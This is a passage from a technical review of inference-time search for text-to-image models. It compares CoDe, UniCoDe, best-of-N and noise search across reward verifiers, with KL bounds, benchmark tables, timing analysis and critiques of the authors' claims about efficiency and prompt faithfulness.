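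Scores on small benchmarks also vary by chance. With one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and a true score of 60, the standard error is about 2 points, or about 3 for the difference between two independent runs. Using the same prompts for both methods reduces the error in the difference, but variation from the random starting noise remains. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* measured this variation alone, using the geometric mean of Soft-TIFA as the score. With one image per prompt, it was 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Using four images per prompt halved it.

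Human studies also need enough prompts. Ma, Shui and colleagues compared images on 100 prompts, which was ample for the 87% win rate they found for selection by HPSv3 over selection by ImageReward. A method that wins 55% of the time needs almost 400 comparisons, each on a different prompt, before a 95% confidence interval excludes an even split. Using four raters on each of 100 prompts would reduce disagreement about individual pictures, but one method could still have been lucky on those 100 prompts.

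## CoDe: selecting among candidates every few denoising steps

Best-of-N compares only finished images, so it cannot abandon a weak candidate early or build on a strong one. CoDe (controlled denoising) compares candidates every few denoising steps. It generates several continuations of one partial image, keeps the most promising one and repeats. Singh and colleagues claim that this gives a favourable trade-off between reward, prompt faithfulness and inference cost. Their measurements mostly support the claim for reward, but their evidence on faithfulness is limited, and some of their statements about speed contradict their own timings.

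### The algorithm

CoDe has two settings, the number of candidates N and the block size B. For a prompt c it works as follows:

1. Draw a picture of pure noise, x_T.
2. From the current picture x_t, run the base model's ordinary sampler N separate times for B steps, with different random noise each time.
3. Form the clean estimate of each of the N results and score it with the reward.
4. Keep the result with the highest score and discard the rest.
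5. Go back to step 2 with the kept picture, until t reaches 0.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

x_{t−B} = argmax r(x̂₀(x^(n)), c) over n = 1, …, N, with each x^(n) drawn from p(x_{t−B} | x_t, c)

A deterministic sampler would not work here, because all N continuations of the same picture would be identical.

If B = T, there is only one block, so the reward model scores finished images and CoDe becomes best-of-N, provided that each candidate starts from its own noise. If B = 1, CoDe selects a candidate after every denoising step. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) published this stepwise selection as SVDD-PM in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*.

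The general form of Li and colleagues' method is less greedy. It picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ r(x̂₀, c)), where λ is the reward weight. With unlimited candidates, and the true value function in place of the clean estimate's reward, this would reproduce the ideal step towards the reward-tilted distribution. In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues take the highest-scoring candidate, as CoDe does, which is equivalent to using an infinite λ with a finite set of candidates. The algorithm therefore no longer includes λ, and N and B determine how far the images move from the base model.

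Singh and colleagues' claim that CoDe is still almost optimal is doubtful. They argue that it lies between two methods that each come close to the best possible reward for a given KL divergence, but in their own experiments one of those methods, stepwise selection, diverges much further than best-of-N. They took the blockwise idea from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), where a block is a run of words and selection reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. However, that paper notes that blockwise selection is not designed to solve the KL objective optimally for the complete output.

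A variant, CoDe(η), starts from a reference image supplied by the user, such as a painting whose style the result should share. It adds noise to the reference, as in training, but only up to step τ = ηT, then runs blockwise selection for the remaining τ steps. A smaller η preserves more of the reference and takes less compute because there are fewer denoising steps, while η = 1 gives ordinary CoDe. The idea of starting from a partially noised image comes from SDEdit, an image-editing method that does no selection.

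### What a selection costs, and how far it can move the images

The table compares the three selection methods with 40 candidates and 500 denoising steps.

| | Block size | Selections | Denoiser calls | Reward queries | Upper bound on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 500 | 1 | 20,000 | 40 | 2.7 |
| CoDe | 5 | 100 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 271 |
| Stepwise selection | 1 | 500 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,357 |

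The number of denoiser calls is N × T in every row, or twice that with classifier-free guidance. Each clean estimate takes a denoiser call, but the sampler can reuse the winner's prediction for the first step of the next block because all N continuations start from the same image. An implementation that recomputes this prediction makes more calls. The sampler queries the reward model N × T/B times, so shorter blocks require more decoder and reward-model computation.

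The last column uses the bound for best-of-N, which has a short derivation. Rank all the results that one block could produce by their scores, and let u be the fraction of results that score lower than a given one. Under the base model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N independent draws has density N·u^(N−1), so its divergence from the base model is

∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) · log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

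For N = 40 this is 3.69 − 0.975, or about 2.71 nats. Ties make the true value smaller. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. For images, Singh and colleagues rely on Mroueh's extension of the bound, from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

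The divergence of a whole sampling path is the sum of the expected divergences of its blocks. With T/B blocks, Beirami and colleagues' argument gives

KL(CoDe ‖ base) ≤ (T/B) · [log N − (N − 1)/N]

Halving B doubles the bound. Singh and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but their own formula makes it inversely proportional to B.

This is only an upper bound, since it measures divergence between denoising paths, and for images it may be very loose. An early selection that favours a chance feature can add 2.71 nats to the bound without adding to the divergence of the finished images, if later steps erase that feature.

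An idealised case helps explain why frequent selection is so effective. Suppose each of 100 blocks makes an independent, normally distributed contribution to the final reward, the total has a standard deviation of 1, and the clean estimate gives each contribution exactly.

| | Denoiser calls | Mean gain in reward (standard deviations) | Smallest KL that allows this gain | Upper bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
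| Best-of-40 | 20,000 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| CoDe, N = 2 | 1,000 | 5.6 | 16 | 19 |
| CoDe, N = 40 | 20,000 | 21.6 | 233 | 271 |

Selecting between two candidates per block gives a higher reward than choosing the best of 40 complete images, with a twentieth of the denoiser calls. Best-of-N would need tens of millions of images to match it. Real sampling falls far short of this, because early clean estimates are unreliable and the effects of successive blocks are not independent. Hardly any real picture has a reward 21 standard deviations above the average, as in the last row, so a sampler that selects this hard is likely to find images that score highly because of errors in the reward model.

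### A test on points in a plane

Singh and colleagues first tested CoDe on a small diffusion model trained on two-dimensional points from three overlapping Gaussian clusters, centred at (5, 3), (3, 7) and (7, 7), each with a standard deviation of 2. The reward peaked at (14, 3), about four standard deviations from the nearest centre. They varied each method's main setting and plotted its win rate, the share of samples with a higher reward than the base model's, against KL divergence.

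Best-of-N gave the best trade-off, and CoDe matched it. With 2 to 10 candidates, CoDe covered the same range as best-of-N with 30 to 500, and Singh and colleagues conclude that CoDe is 10 to 15 times more efficient. Stepwise selection reached high win rates but diverged much more, even with two candidates. The gradient methods DPS and Universal Guidance also diverged more, because strong guidance drew their samples towards the peak of the reward.

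Singh and colleagues estimated these divergences from samples because they found the bound too loose in this setting. They generated 1,000 points from each model, fitted one Gaussian to each set and computed the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. A single Gaussian describes three clusters poorly, so the exact positions of the curves are not very reliable. The gap between stepwise selection and the other selection methods is more reliable, because a second experiment shows its cause directly. When they moved the reward peak further away, stepwise selection kept its reward high, but practically every run ended at the same point, and the variance of its samples fell to about 0.0001, compared with 4 within each original cluster.

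In the same experiment, the reward of best-of-N dropped sharply with distance for both 10 and 50 candidates. CoDe's reward dropped much less with blocks of 80 steps than with blocks of 320. CoDe(η) with η = 0.6 maintained its reward with both block sizes, but its reference points came from the reward distribution itself, so each run began with a noisy copy of a high-reward sample. For a reward peak inside the base distribution, at (5, 3), CoDe had a slightly higher average reward than best-of-N but a lower win rate.

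### Smaller image files

The main image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 steps. In the first experiment, the reward was compressibility, which is higher for smaller JPEG files. Gradient guidance cannot use this reward directly, so the comparison includes only selection methods. Singh and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 12 settings and divided every score by the base model's.

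| Method | N | Reward | FID | CMMD | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| CoDe, B = 5 | 20 | 1.54 | 2.01 | 12.83 | 0.97 |
| CoDe, B = 5 | 40 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 32.70 | 0.95 |
| Stepwise selection | 40 | 1.83 | 2.86 | 61.75 | 0.88 |

The appendix gives the values of N, which strengthen the case for CoDe. Best-of-N used 100 candidates and 50,000 denoiser calls. CoDe with 20 candidates made a fifth as many calls and gained more than twice as much reward, but it needed 2,000 reward queries instead of 100.

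All the methods in the table lie on the Pareto frontier for reward and CLIPScore, so a stricter test is to compare CoDe with a mixture of other methods. Using stepwise selection for 78% of the images and the base model for the rest would match the average reward of 1.65 that CoDe achieves with N = 40, but the average CLIPScore would be about 0.91, compared with CoDe's 0.95. CoDe's advantage is smaller on CMMD, which squares the distance between distributions. The mixture would score roughly 0.78² × 61.75, or 38, compared with CoDe's 33. The advantage is clear with N = 20, where CoDe scores 13 and a mixture with the same reward would score about 26. N = 20 looks like the better compromise, since its reward is 0.11 lower than with N = 40 but its CMMD is less than half as large.

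Li and colleagues had already compared stepwise selection with best-of-N on the same base model, using 50 steps, 20 candidates and roughly equal computing time. The median compressibility score, which is the negative of file size, improved from −101 for the base model to −71 with best-of-N and −51 with stepwise selection. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, the medians were 5.62, 6.11 and 6.14, so stepwise selection had almost no advantage over best-of-N. A plausible reason is that file size depends on fine texture and smooth backgrounds, which a sampler can adjust gradually. Visual appeal may depend more on composition, which takes shape while estimates of the clean image are still poor.

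Another of Singh and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They selected among 40 candidates at every step in one half of denoising and every five steps in the other. Both orders need 12,000 reward queries. Selecting at every step in the second half gave a reward of 1.76 and a CLIPScore of 0.95, compared with 1.69 and 0.94 when they did so in the first half. They suggest that stronger selection in the first half might work better for a reward that depends on the arrangement of objects, but they did not test this.

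### Starting from a reference image

In a version of the compressibility task with reference images, Singh and colleagues report that CoDe(η) reached almost the same reward as stepwise selection with less than half the KL divergence. Both divergences are upper bounds calculated from N, B, η and T. For the settings behind their table of results, the formula gives 217 nats for CoDe with 40 candidates and 436 for stepwise selection with 7. The bound is halved because of the chosen settings, which does not show that the images diverged half as much. The measured differences are smaller, with a CMMD of 49 and an FID of 3.08 for CoDe, compared with 70 and 3.54 for stepwise selection.

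In the same settings, CoDe used more compute than stepwise selection and earned less reward. Stepwise selection with 7 candidates reached a reward of 1.48 with 2,800 denoiser calls and 2,800 reward queries, while CoDe reached 1.34 with 16,000 calls and 3,200 queries. CoDe was more faithful to the prompt, with a CLIPScore of 0.97 compared with 0.89. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that stepwise selection earns more reward for the same compute when the goal is to match a reference style.

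In three more tasks, the sampler had to match a reference image's style, face or coarse brushstrokes. Here the evaluation included I-Gram, a score that compares texture statistics computed by VGG, an image classifier not used for guidance. The table gives averages over the three tasks, relative to SDEdit, which starts from the same noised references but uses no reward.

| Method, starting from the reference | I-Gram | CLIPScore |
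|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| DPS | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| Universal Guidance | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| CoDe(η) | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| Stepwise selection | 1.64 | 0.94 |

This is the paper's best evidence for a favourable trade-off, because CoDe nearly equals stepwise selection on a score it did not optimise and follows the prompt as well as best-of-N does. However, the comparison with SDEdit does not show the full loss of prompt faithfulness. SDEdit's own CLIPScore is about 0.90 of the base model's, since part of each picture comes from the reference instead of the prompt. CoDe(η)'s CLIPScore is 0.87 of the base model's. CoDe without the reference start reaches 0.99, but its I-Gram score is only 1.30 times the base model's, compared with 3.19 times for CoDe(η).

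### Aesthetic quality, and the evidence on faithfulness

When the reward is differentiable, gradient guidance is an alternative to CoDe. Singh and colleagues compared CoDe with three refinements of DPS (Universal Guidance, FreeDoM and MPGD), using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. The scores are again relative to the base model.

| Method | Reward | FID | CMMD | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
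| Best-of-N | 1.10 | 1.98 | 6.41 | 0.99 |
| MPGD | 1.22 | 6.55 | 57.63 | 0.93 |
| CoDe | 1.27 | 2.59 | 6.60 | 0.99 |
| FreeDoM | 1.29 | 4.07 | 22.45 | 0.95 |
| Universal Guidance | 1.30 | 7.53 | 65.05 | 0.86 |

CoDe comes within 0.03 of the highest reward and loses almost no CLIPScore. Its gain in reward is more than twice that of best-of-N, at nearly the same CMMD. The table omits stepwise selection, so we cannot tell from these figures whether selecting after blocks of several steps is better than selecting after every step for this reward.

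The gap between CoDe and the gradient methods depends heavily on how the gradient methods are set up. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025), which shares two authors with the CoDe paper, repeated the comparison with the same base model and predictor but different settings. Universal Guidance had a relative reward of 1.26 and a CLIPScore of 0.97, FreeDoM had 1.27 and 0.98, and CoDe with 40 candidates had 1.19 and 1.00. CoDe was still the most faithful of the three, but Universal Guidance's loss in CLIPScore shrank from 14% to 3%, and both gradient methods now had clearly higher rewards than CoDe.

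The CoDe paper measures prompt faithfulness only with CLIPScore, which often misses errors of composition. Many of the prompts would not reveal such errors anyway, since they name a single subject, such as a portrait of a woman. CLIPScore also overlaps somewhat with the aesthetic and style rewards, which both run on CLIP. The compressibility reward does not use CLIP, so the drop to 0.88 for stepwise selection on that task is more informative. The drop is not small, considering that Universal Guidance had a CLIPScore of 0.79 in the style task, where Singh and colleagues observed that the Eiffel Tower and the woman in the prompts were fading from its pictures. The results therefore support only the conclusion that CoDe usually keeps the main subject recognisable where stronger guidance starts to lose it. It is unknown whether CoDe preserves the details of a complicated prompt.

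### Running time

Singh and colleagues timed the methods on A100 graphics cards and averaged the results over the style, face and brushstroke tasks.

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Base model | 14 |
| DPS | 82 |
| Best-of-N | 267 |
| CoDe(η) | 336 |
| CoDe | 489 |
| Universal Guidance | 1,241 |
| Stepwise selection | 1,399 |

CoDe takes 1.8 times as long as best-of-N here, although the main text describes it as faster. CoDe(η) is also slower than best-of-N, even though it skips more than a third of the steps. The appendix's statement that both versions of CoDe "closely follow" best-of-N is more accurate. By average runtime, CoDe(η) is 3.7 times as fast as Universal Guidance and plain CoDe is 2.5 times as fast, less than the fourfold advantage stated in the main text. On the face task, Universal Guidance was slightly faster than plain CoDe, at 543 seconds compared with 583.

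The number of candidates explains most of the pattern. According to the appendix, the selection methods used N = 100 in these tasks, so each made 50,000 denoiser calls. Generating 100 images one after another would take 1,412 seconds. Best-of-N took 267, so it must have run the candidates in parallel, at about 5 milliseconds per call instead of 28. Compared with best-of-N, CoDe made 9,900 more reward queries and took 222 seconds longer, or 22 milliseconds per extra query. Stepwise selection made 49,900 more queries than best-of-N and took 1,133 seconds longer, or 23 milliseconds per extra query. The similar time per query suggests that scoring accounts for nearly all of the difference in running time between the three methods. Decoding and scoring one candidate takes about as long as four denoiser calls at the parallel rate, so counting only denoiser calls would miss most of stepwise selection's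 running time.

CoDe can still reach a given reward faster because it needs fewer candidates. At the rates above, CoDe with 20 candidates would take about 100 seconds. In the compressibility test, this setting beat best-of-100, which takes 267 seconds. The claim that CoDe is 10 to 15 times more efficient needs a larger correction, since it counts only candidates and comes from the experiment on points in a plane, where scoring takes almost no computation. If 10 candidates matched 100 to 150 complete images for Stable Diffusion, CoDe would take about 49 seconds and best-of-N between 267 and 400, making CoDe five to eight times faster. These estimates assume that small batches run as efficiently as large ones, which favours CoDe.

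### Adding gradients: UniCoDe

Selection can only choose from what the base model produces, so UniCoDe, proposed by Goyal and colleagues, first moves the candidates toward higher reward. It keeps N partial images in parallel and, at regular intervals, shifts each one along the gradient of the reward, as DPS does. The size of the shift adapts to the length of the gradient and to the strength of classifier-free guidance at that step. Every five steps, UniCoDe also scores all the candidates and selects among them. One version copies the best candidate to every position, as CoDe does. Another fills each position by a random draw that favors higher-scoring candidates, so that one that scores low early on can still be kept. The choice between the two versions made little difference, and nearly all of the improvement came from the gradients.

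Goyal and colleagues compared UniCoDe, which used about four candidates on average, with CoDe at N = 4 and N = 40. All figures are relative to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Target reward | Method | Reward | CMMD | CLIPScore | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | CoDe, N = 4 | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 22 |
| | CoDe, N = 40 | 1.19 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 180 |
| | UniCoDe | 1.61 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 41 |
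| PickScore | CoDe, N = 4 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 5.7 |
| | CoDe, N = 40 | 1.11 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 51 |
| | UniCoDe | 1.11 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 13.5 |

With PickScore, a reward that takes the prompt into account, UniCoDe matched the reward of CoDe with 40 candidates in about a quarter of the time, and it diverged less from the base model. Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UniCoDe took 12 times as long as the base model and CoDe with 30 candidates took 43 times as long. The saving partly reflects how they ran CoDe. With 40 candidates, it took 51 times as long as the base model, which suggests little or no parallel processing. At the rates in Singh and colleagues' timings, it would take only about 14 times as long, and most of UniCoDe's speed advantage would disappear. UniCoDe could also process its candidates in parallel, but it would gain less because it has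 fewer of them and its backward passes use a lot of memory.

The aesthetic result deserves more suspicion. Goyal and colleagues write that UniCoDe avoids reward hacking, citing the unchanged CLIPScore and the look of sample images. If their base images scored about 5.6, as Li and colleagues' did with the same base model and predictor, a 61% increase would bring the average to about 9. The human ratings behind the predictor run from 1 to 10, and only a tenth of Li and colleagues' images from stepwise selection scored 6.5 or higher. Such a large increase may well come partly from exploiting the predictor's errors. CLIPScore might not detect this, because an image can exaggerate whatever the predictor favours and still show the right animal. A held-out preference model or human raters would be a better check, but the comparison includes neither.

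UniCoDe loses its advantage when the reward has no gradient. For compressibility, Goyal and colleagues estimated one by nudging each partial image in random directions and comparing the resulting scores. A partial image contains so many numbers that even an estimate from 50 trials was noisy, so they raised the number of candidates to 35. UniCoDe then reached the same reward as CoDe with 40 candidates, 3.22 times the base model's, but it took 239 times as long as the base model, compared with 46 times for CoDe. Goyal and colleagues recommend selection alone for rewards of this kind.

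## Searching over starting noise with different scoring models

CoDe needs fresh noise during sampling to produce different candidates. FLUX.1-dev and most other flow models normally run with a deterministic solver, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Ma and colleagues therefore search for good starting noise in their work on inference-time scaling. They also change the model that scores the candidates while keeping the generator and amount of computation fixed. Their results suggest that the loss of faithfulness depends much more on the scoring model than on the search method.

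### Verifiers and search algorithms

The framework has two parts, each of which can be swapped out. A *verifier* scores a picture, usually together with its prompt, and that score becomes the target reward. An *algorithm* uses the scores to select which noise to try.

Ma and colleagues distinguish verifiers by the information they use. An oracle verifier is the final evaluation metric itself, which a real user would rarely have. Supervised verifiers, such as CLIP or ImageReward, are separate pretrained models. Self-supervised verifiers do not use the prompt and instead measure how similar an estimate of the clean image from late in sampling is to the final image. They worked well for ImageNet classes, but on FLUX.1-dev they never raised CLIPScore and raised ImageReward from 0.97 to at most 1.04.

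The simplest algorithm, random search, is best-of-N with a new starting noise for each candidate.

Zero-order search improves one starting noise in small steps, without computing a gradient:

1. Draw random noise as the pivot.
2. Draw N neighbours, all at the same fixed distance from the pivot.
3. Complete a picture from each neighbour and score it.
4. Make the best neighbour the new pivot and go back to step 2.

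Search over paths works on partly denoised pictures:

1. Draw N starting noises and denoise each one to a chosen noise level.
2. Make M copies of each result and add different fresh noise to each copy, which takes it back to a higher noise level.
3. Denoise all the copies to slightly below the level they had before step 2, score their clean estimates and keep the best N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left, then keep the best of the N finished pictures.

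By default, search over paths starts at time 0.11, goes back up to 0.89 and comes down to 0.08. If these are times on the straight path from image (0) to noise (1), the verifier scores nearly finished pictures and avoids the blurred early estimates that cause problems for CoDe. But each round would then cover four-fifths of the path again and could change most of the picture, which would make the search less local than Ma and colleagues describe.

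### The same search with four verifiers

The main experiment used FLUX.1-dev on the 200 prompts of DrawBench. Each picture takes 30 denoiser calls, and each search was allowed 2,880 calls, enough for random search to generate 96 complete pictures. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured 23 seconds per picture for this model at 20 steps on an A100 graphics card in *SANA 1.5*. Generating 96 pictures would therefore take 37 minutes at 20 steps, and longer at the 30 steps used in this experiment.

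The verifiers were the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward and an ensemble of all three. The ensemble ranks the candidates by each score separately and chooses the one with the best average rank, so the scores' different scales do not affect the choice. The grader in the last column is Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the search.

| Verifier (random search) | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grader |
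|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

All four searches choose among 96 images from the same model, so they make the same number of denoiser calls and have the same upper bound on KL divergence, about 3.6 nats. Their CLIPScores still range from 0.69 to 0.82. Searching by either aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowers the other, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. Searching with ImageReward, which responds to both visual appeal and prompt match, lowers neither.

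The losses are small, with CLIPScore falling by about 3% in the aesthetic search. Ma and colleagues argue that selection cannot ruin individual pictures the way heavy fine-tuning can, because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the base model. But an ordinary sample can still miss part of the prompt.

The grader's scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. In the aesthetic search, the grade rises by 1.75 points even though CLIPScore falls. Ma and colleagues break down the grade only for the ensemble, in a run with 64 search iterations. In that run, the rating for accuracy to the prompt rose from 89.4 to 93.8, originality from 67.6 to 75.4 and emotional resonance from 74.0 to 79.3, while the other two ratings barely changed. Accuracy contributed about a quarter of the total gain. Without a similar breakdown for the aesthetic search, its higher grade could hide a loss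 of accuracy.

*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, by Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), repeats the experiment on Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model that builds a picture from discrete tokens, starting with a coarse version and adding detail over 13 scales. Choosing the best of 390 pictures by aesthetic score raised that score from 6.06 to 7.19, but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67 and ImageReward from 0.94 to 0.87. Choosing by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore to 0.80 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.83. Choosing by ImageReward again lowered neither the aesthetic score nor CLIPScore. Since Infinity has no denoising process, the trade-off can't be specific to diffusion.

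Riise and colleagues also found that the best score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Aesthetic search with 54 images achieved about three-quarters of the gain it achieved with 390, but CLIPScore had already fallen to 0.68. On FLUX.1-dev, searching with the ensemble raised the accuracy rating by 2.0 points after 4 iterations and by 4.5 points after 64. A small search looks like the better choice for most uses.

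### Why the ensemble loses to ImageReward

The ensemble had the highest grade on DrawBench, which covers many qualities. T2I-CompBench mainly tests prompt faithfulness. Ma and colleagues ran random search on its 1,800 validation prompts, using 1,920 denoiser calls to generate 64 candidates for each selected picture.

| Verifier | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Numeracy | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
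| No search | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

Searching with the aesthetic predictor improves only the spatial score and clearly lowers the texture score. The texture score may fall because the predictor rates stylised pictures higher, and a surface described as wooden or metallic may be harder to recognise in them. In every category, the ensemble does better than CLIPScore but worse than ImageReward. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to ImageReward to the aesthetic predictor, which carries a third of the ensemble's weight and does not take the prompt into account.

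In an invented example of this, the prompt asks for a red cup and a blue plate, and each verifier ranks three candidates from 1 (best) to 3.

| Candidate | Aesthetic rank | CLIPScore rank | ImageReward rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct colours, flat lighting | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Colours swapped, dramatic lighting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Plate missing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |

The correct picture scores highest on ImageReward alone, but the one with swapped colours scores highest on the ensemble. Without the aesthetic predictor, those two pictures would tie, because CLIPScore also ranks the wrong one higher. CLIPScore may therefore also weaken the ensemble in the real experiment, where CLIPScore does worse than ImageReward in all six categories. The experiment did not include an ensemble of only CLIPScore and ImageReward, which would have helped to separate CLIPScore's effect from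 the aesthetic predictor's.

ImageReward's lead may also be partly an artefact, since it may share errors with the BLIP model that scores colour, shape and texture. But on FLUX.1-dev it also leads on spatial relations and numeracy, which BLIP does not score. On Infinity, by contrast, Riise and colleagues found that ImageReward clearly beat the ensemble only in the three BLIP-scored categories. The ensemble scored higher on spatial relations (0.29 to 0.27) and matched it on numeracy. LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language verifier, scored 0.36 on spatial relations but slightly lower than ImageReward on colour, shape and texture.

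An ensemble seems to lose more reward when its members disagree more. On DrawBench, the ensemble achieved 46% of the aesthetic gain from a dedicated search, 55% of the CLIPScore gain and 72% of the ImageReward gain. *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead combined the ranks from HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward. With six candidates from FLUX.1-dev, this ensemble achieved about 80% of the dedicated gain on each of the three scores. All three are models of human preference and probably agree more often than an aesthetic predictor and CLIP do. Agreement reduces the loss of reward, but it also weakens the protection against over-optimisation, because members with the same bias will all give high ranks to the same flawed picture. The paper reports only the scores that guided its searches, so its results cannot show whether this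 happened.

*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) combines verifiers with more varied strengths. A rule-based verifier built on a segmentation model checks which objects are present and where, while CLIP-like models score overall properties such as colour and style. This ensemble suits a benchmark like T2I-CompBench better than an ensemble that includes the aesthetic predictor.

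### Variety, and what local search preserves

A verifier that scores one picture at a time can reduce variety without making any single picture look worse. Ma and colleagues observed this on ImageNet, where the model receives a class label instead of a prompt. They searched with SiT-XL, a diffusion transformer, and used the confidence of a CLIP- or DINO-based classifier as the verifier. As the search continued, the Inception score kept rising, but FID eventually got worse.

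They traced the cause by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to real photographs in a network's feature space, and recall is the share of real photographs that lie close to some generated picture. Precision rose during the search while recall fell. If the classifier is most confident about huskies seen from the front, for example, the search will keep choosing frontal views, so each picture will be a convincing husky but the set will no longer cover the other ways a husky can look.

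An oracle verifier avoided the problem by scoring the whole set of pictures. It started with 1,024 randomly chosen pictures and repeatedly added the batch that brought the set's statistics closest to ImageNet's, until the set had 50,000 pictures. Ma and colleagues regard set-level verifiers as the more fundamental solution, but this one required the final metric and reference statistics in advance. For a user who wants one picture per prompt, a loss of variety between runs may not matter.

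Local search slows the decline in variety because it explores only near randomly drawn noise. Runs that start from different noise tend to end at different images, even if a higher-scoring image exists elsewhere. This effect depends on the step size. When Ma and colleagues let zero-order search take larger steps, it achieved the best Inception score of the three settings they compared, but FID began to worsen after about 1,000 denoiser calls.

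A search method can slow over-optimisation without improving the trade-off, just by being weaker. In the CLIPScore search on DrawBench, random search reached a CLIPScore of 0.82 and an aesthetic score of 5.68. Zero-order search reached 0.81 and 5.72, and search over paths reached 0.81 and 5.71. Using random search for 91% of the prompts and no search for the rest would give about 0.81 and 5.69. The other two methods' remaining advantage of 0.02 or 0.03 in aesthetic score is too small to be conclusive with 200 prompts. Random search also had the highest grade with every verifier, by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

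Later experiments confirm that random search is hard to beat on FLUX.1-dev. Yu and colleagues gave each method enough compute for about six complete images. With ImageReward as the verifier, the average score rose from 0.99 to 1.39 with random search, 1.31 with a greedy version of zero-order search and 1.32 with search over paths. Random search also scored higher than the other two on HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Search over paths adds noise to create branches, which needs extra denoising steps. Only methods that drop weak candidates early did better than random search, and of these, only Yu and colleagues' own method did so on all three scores.

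Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, found a similar weakness on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where they searched over the noise added at each step. Zero-order search raised the CLIP cosine similarity from 0.246 to 0.269. Best-of-4 reached 0.267 with one-twentieth of the denoiser calls. They then gave each candidate a 40% chance of being a completely new draw instead of a neighbour, which raised the similarity to 0.297 with the same number of calls as zero-order search. They attribute the weakness of zero-order search to the random pivot, which usually starts too far from the best region to reach it in small steps. They measured only the target rewards, so the extra gain may have come with more over-optimisation.

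Which search method does better can also depend on whether compute is measured in denoiser calls or running time. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-N with breadth-first search, which repeatedly scores partial pictures and develops the better ones. On the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, breadth-first search did slightly better at the highest budgets when both methods had the same number of denoiser calls, but best-of-N did better when both had the same running time, because breadth-first search spent much of its time on the verifier.

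Guided search does better on autoregressive generators. On Infinity, Riise and colleagues used beam search, which completes and scores several continuations at each scale and keeps the best few beginnings. With 195 pictures and 1,365 forward passes, it raised ImageReward to 1.59. Random search over the same number of pictures took 2,535 passes and reached 1.48. Beam search needs fewer passes because it reuses the computation for shared beginnings. Gao and colleagues found that token order also matters. Beam search gained much more when the first tokens described the whole picture roughly than when they described its top-left corner, because a verifier can judge a rough picture better than a corner.

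### A small model with search against a large one without

The computation used for search could instead be used to run a larger model. Ma and colleagues compared PixArt-Σ (0.6 billion parameters), using random search with the ensemble, against FLUX.1-dev (12 billion parameters) on DrawBench. Compute is given relative to generating one image with FLUX.1-dev.

| Model | Estimated compute | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grader |
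|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no search | 1 | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.06 | 5.94 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 84.67 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.09 | 6.03 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 85.62 |
| PixArt-Σ | 2.59 | 6.20 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 86.95 |

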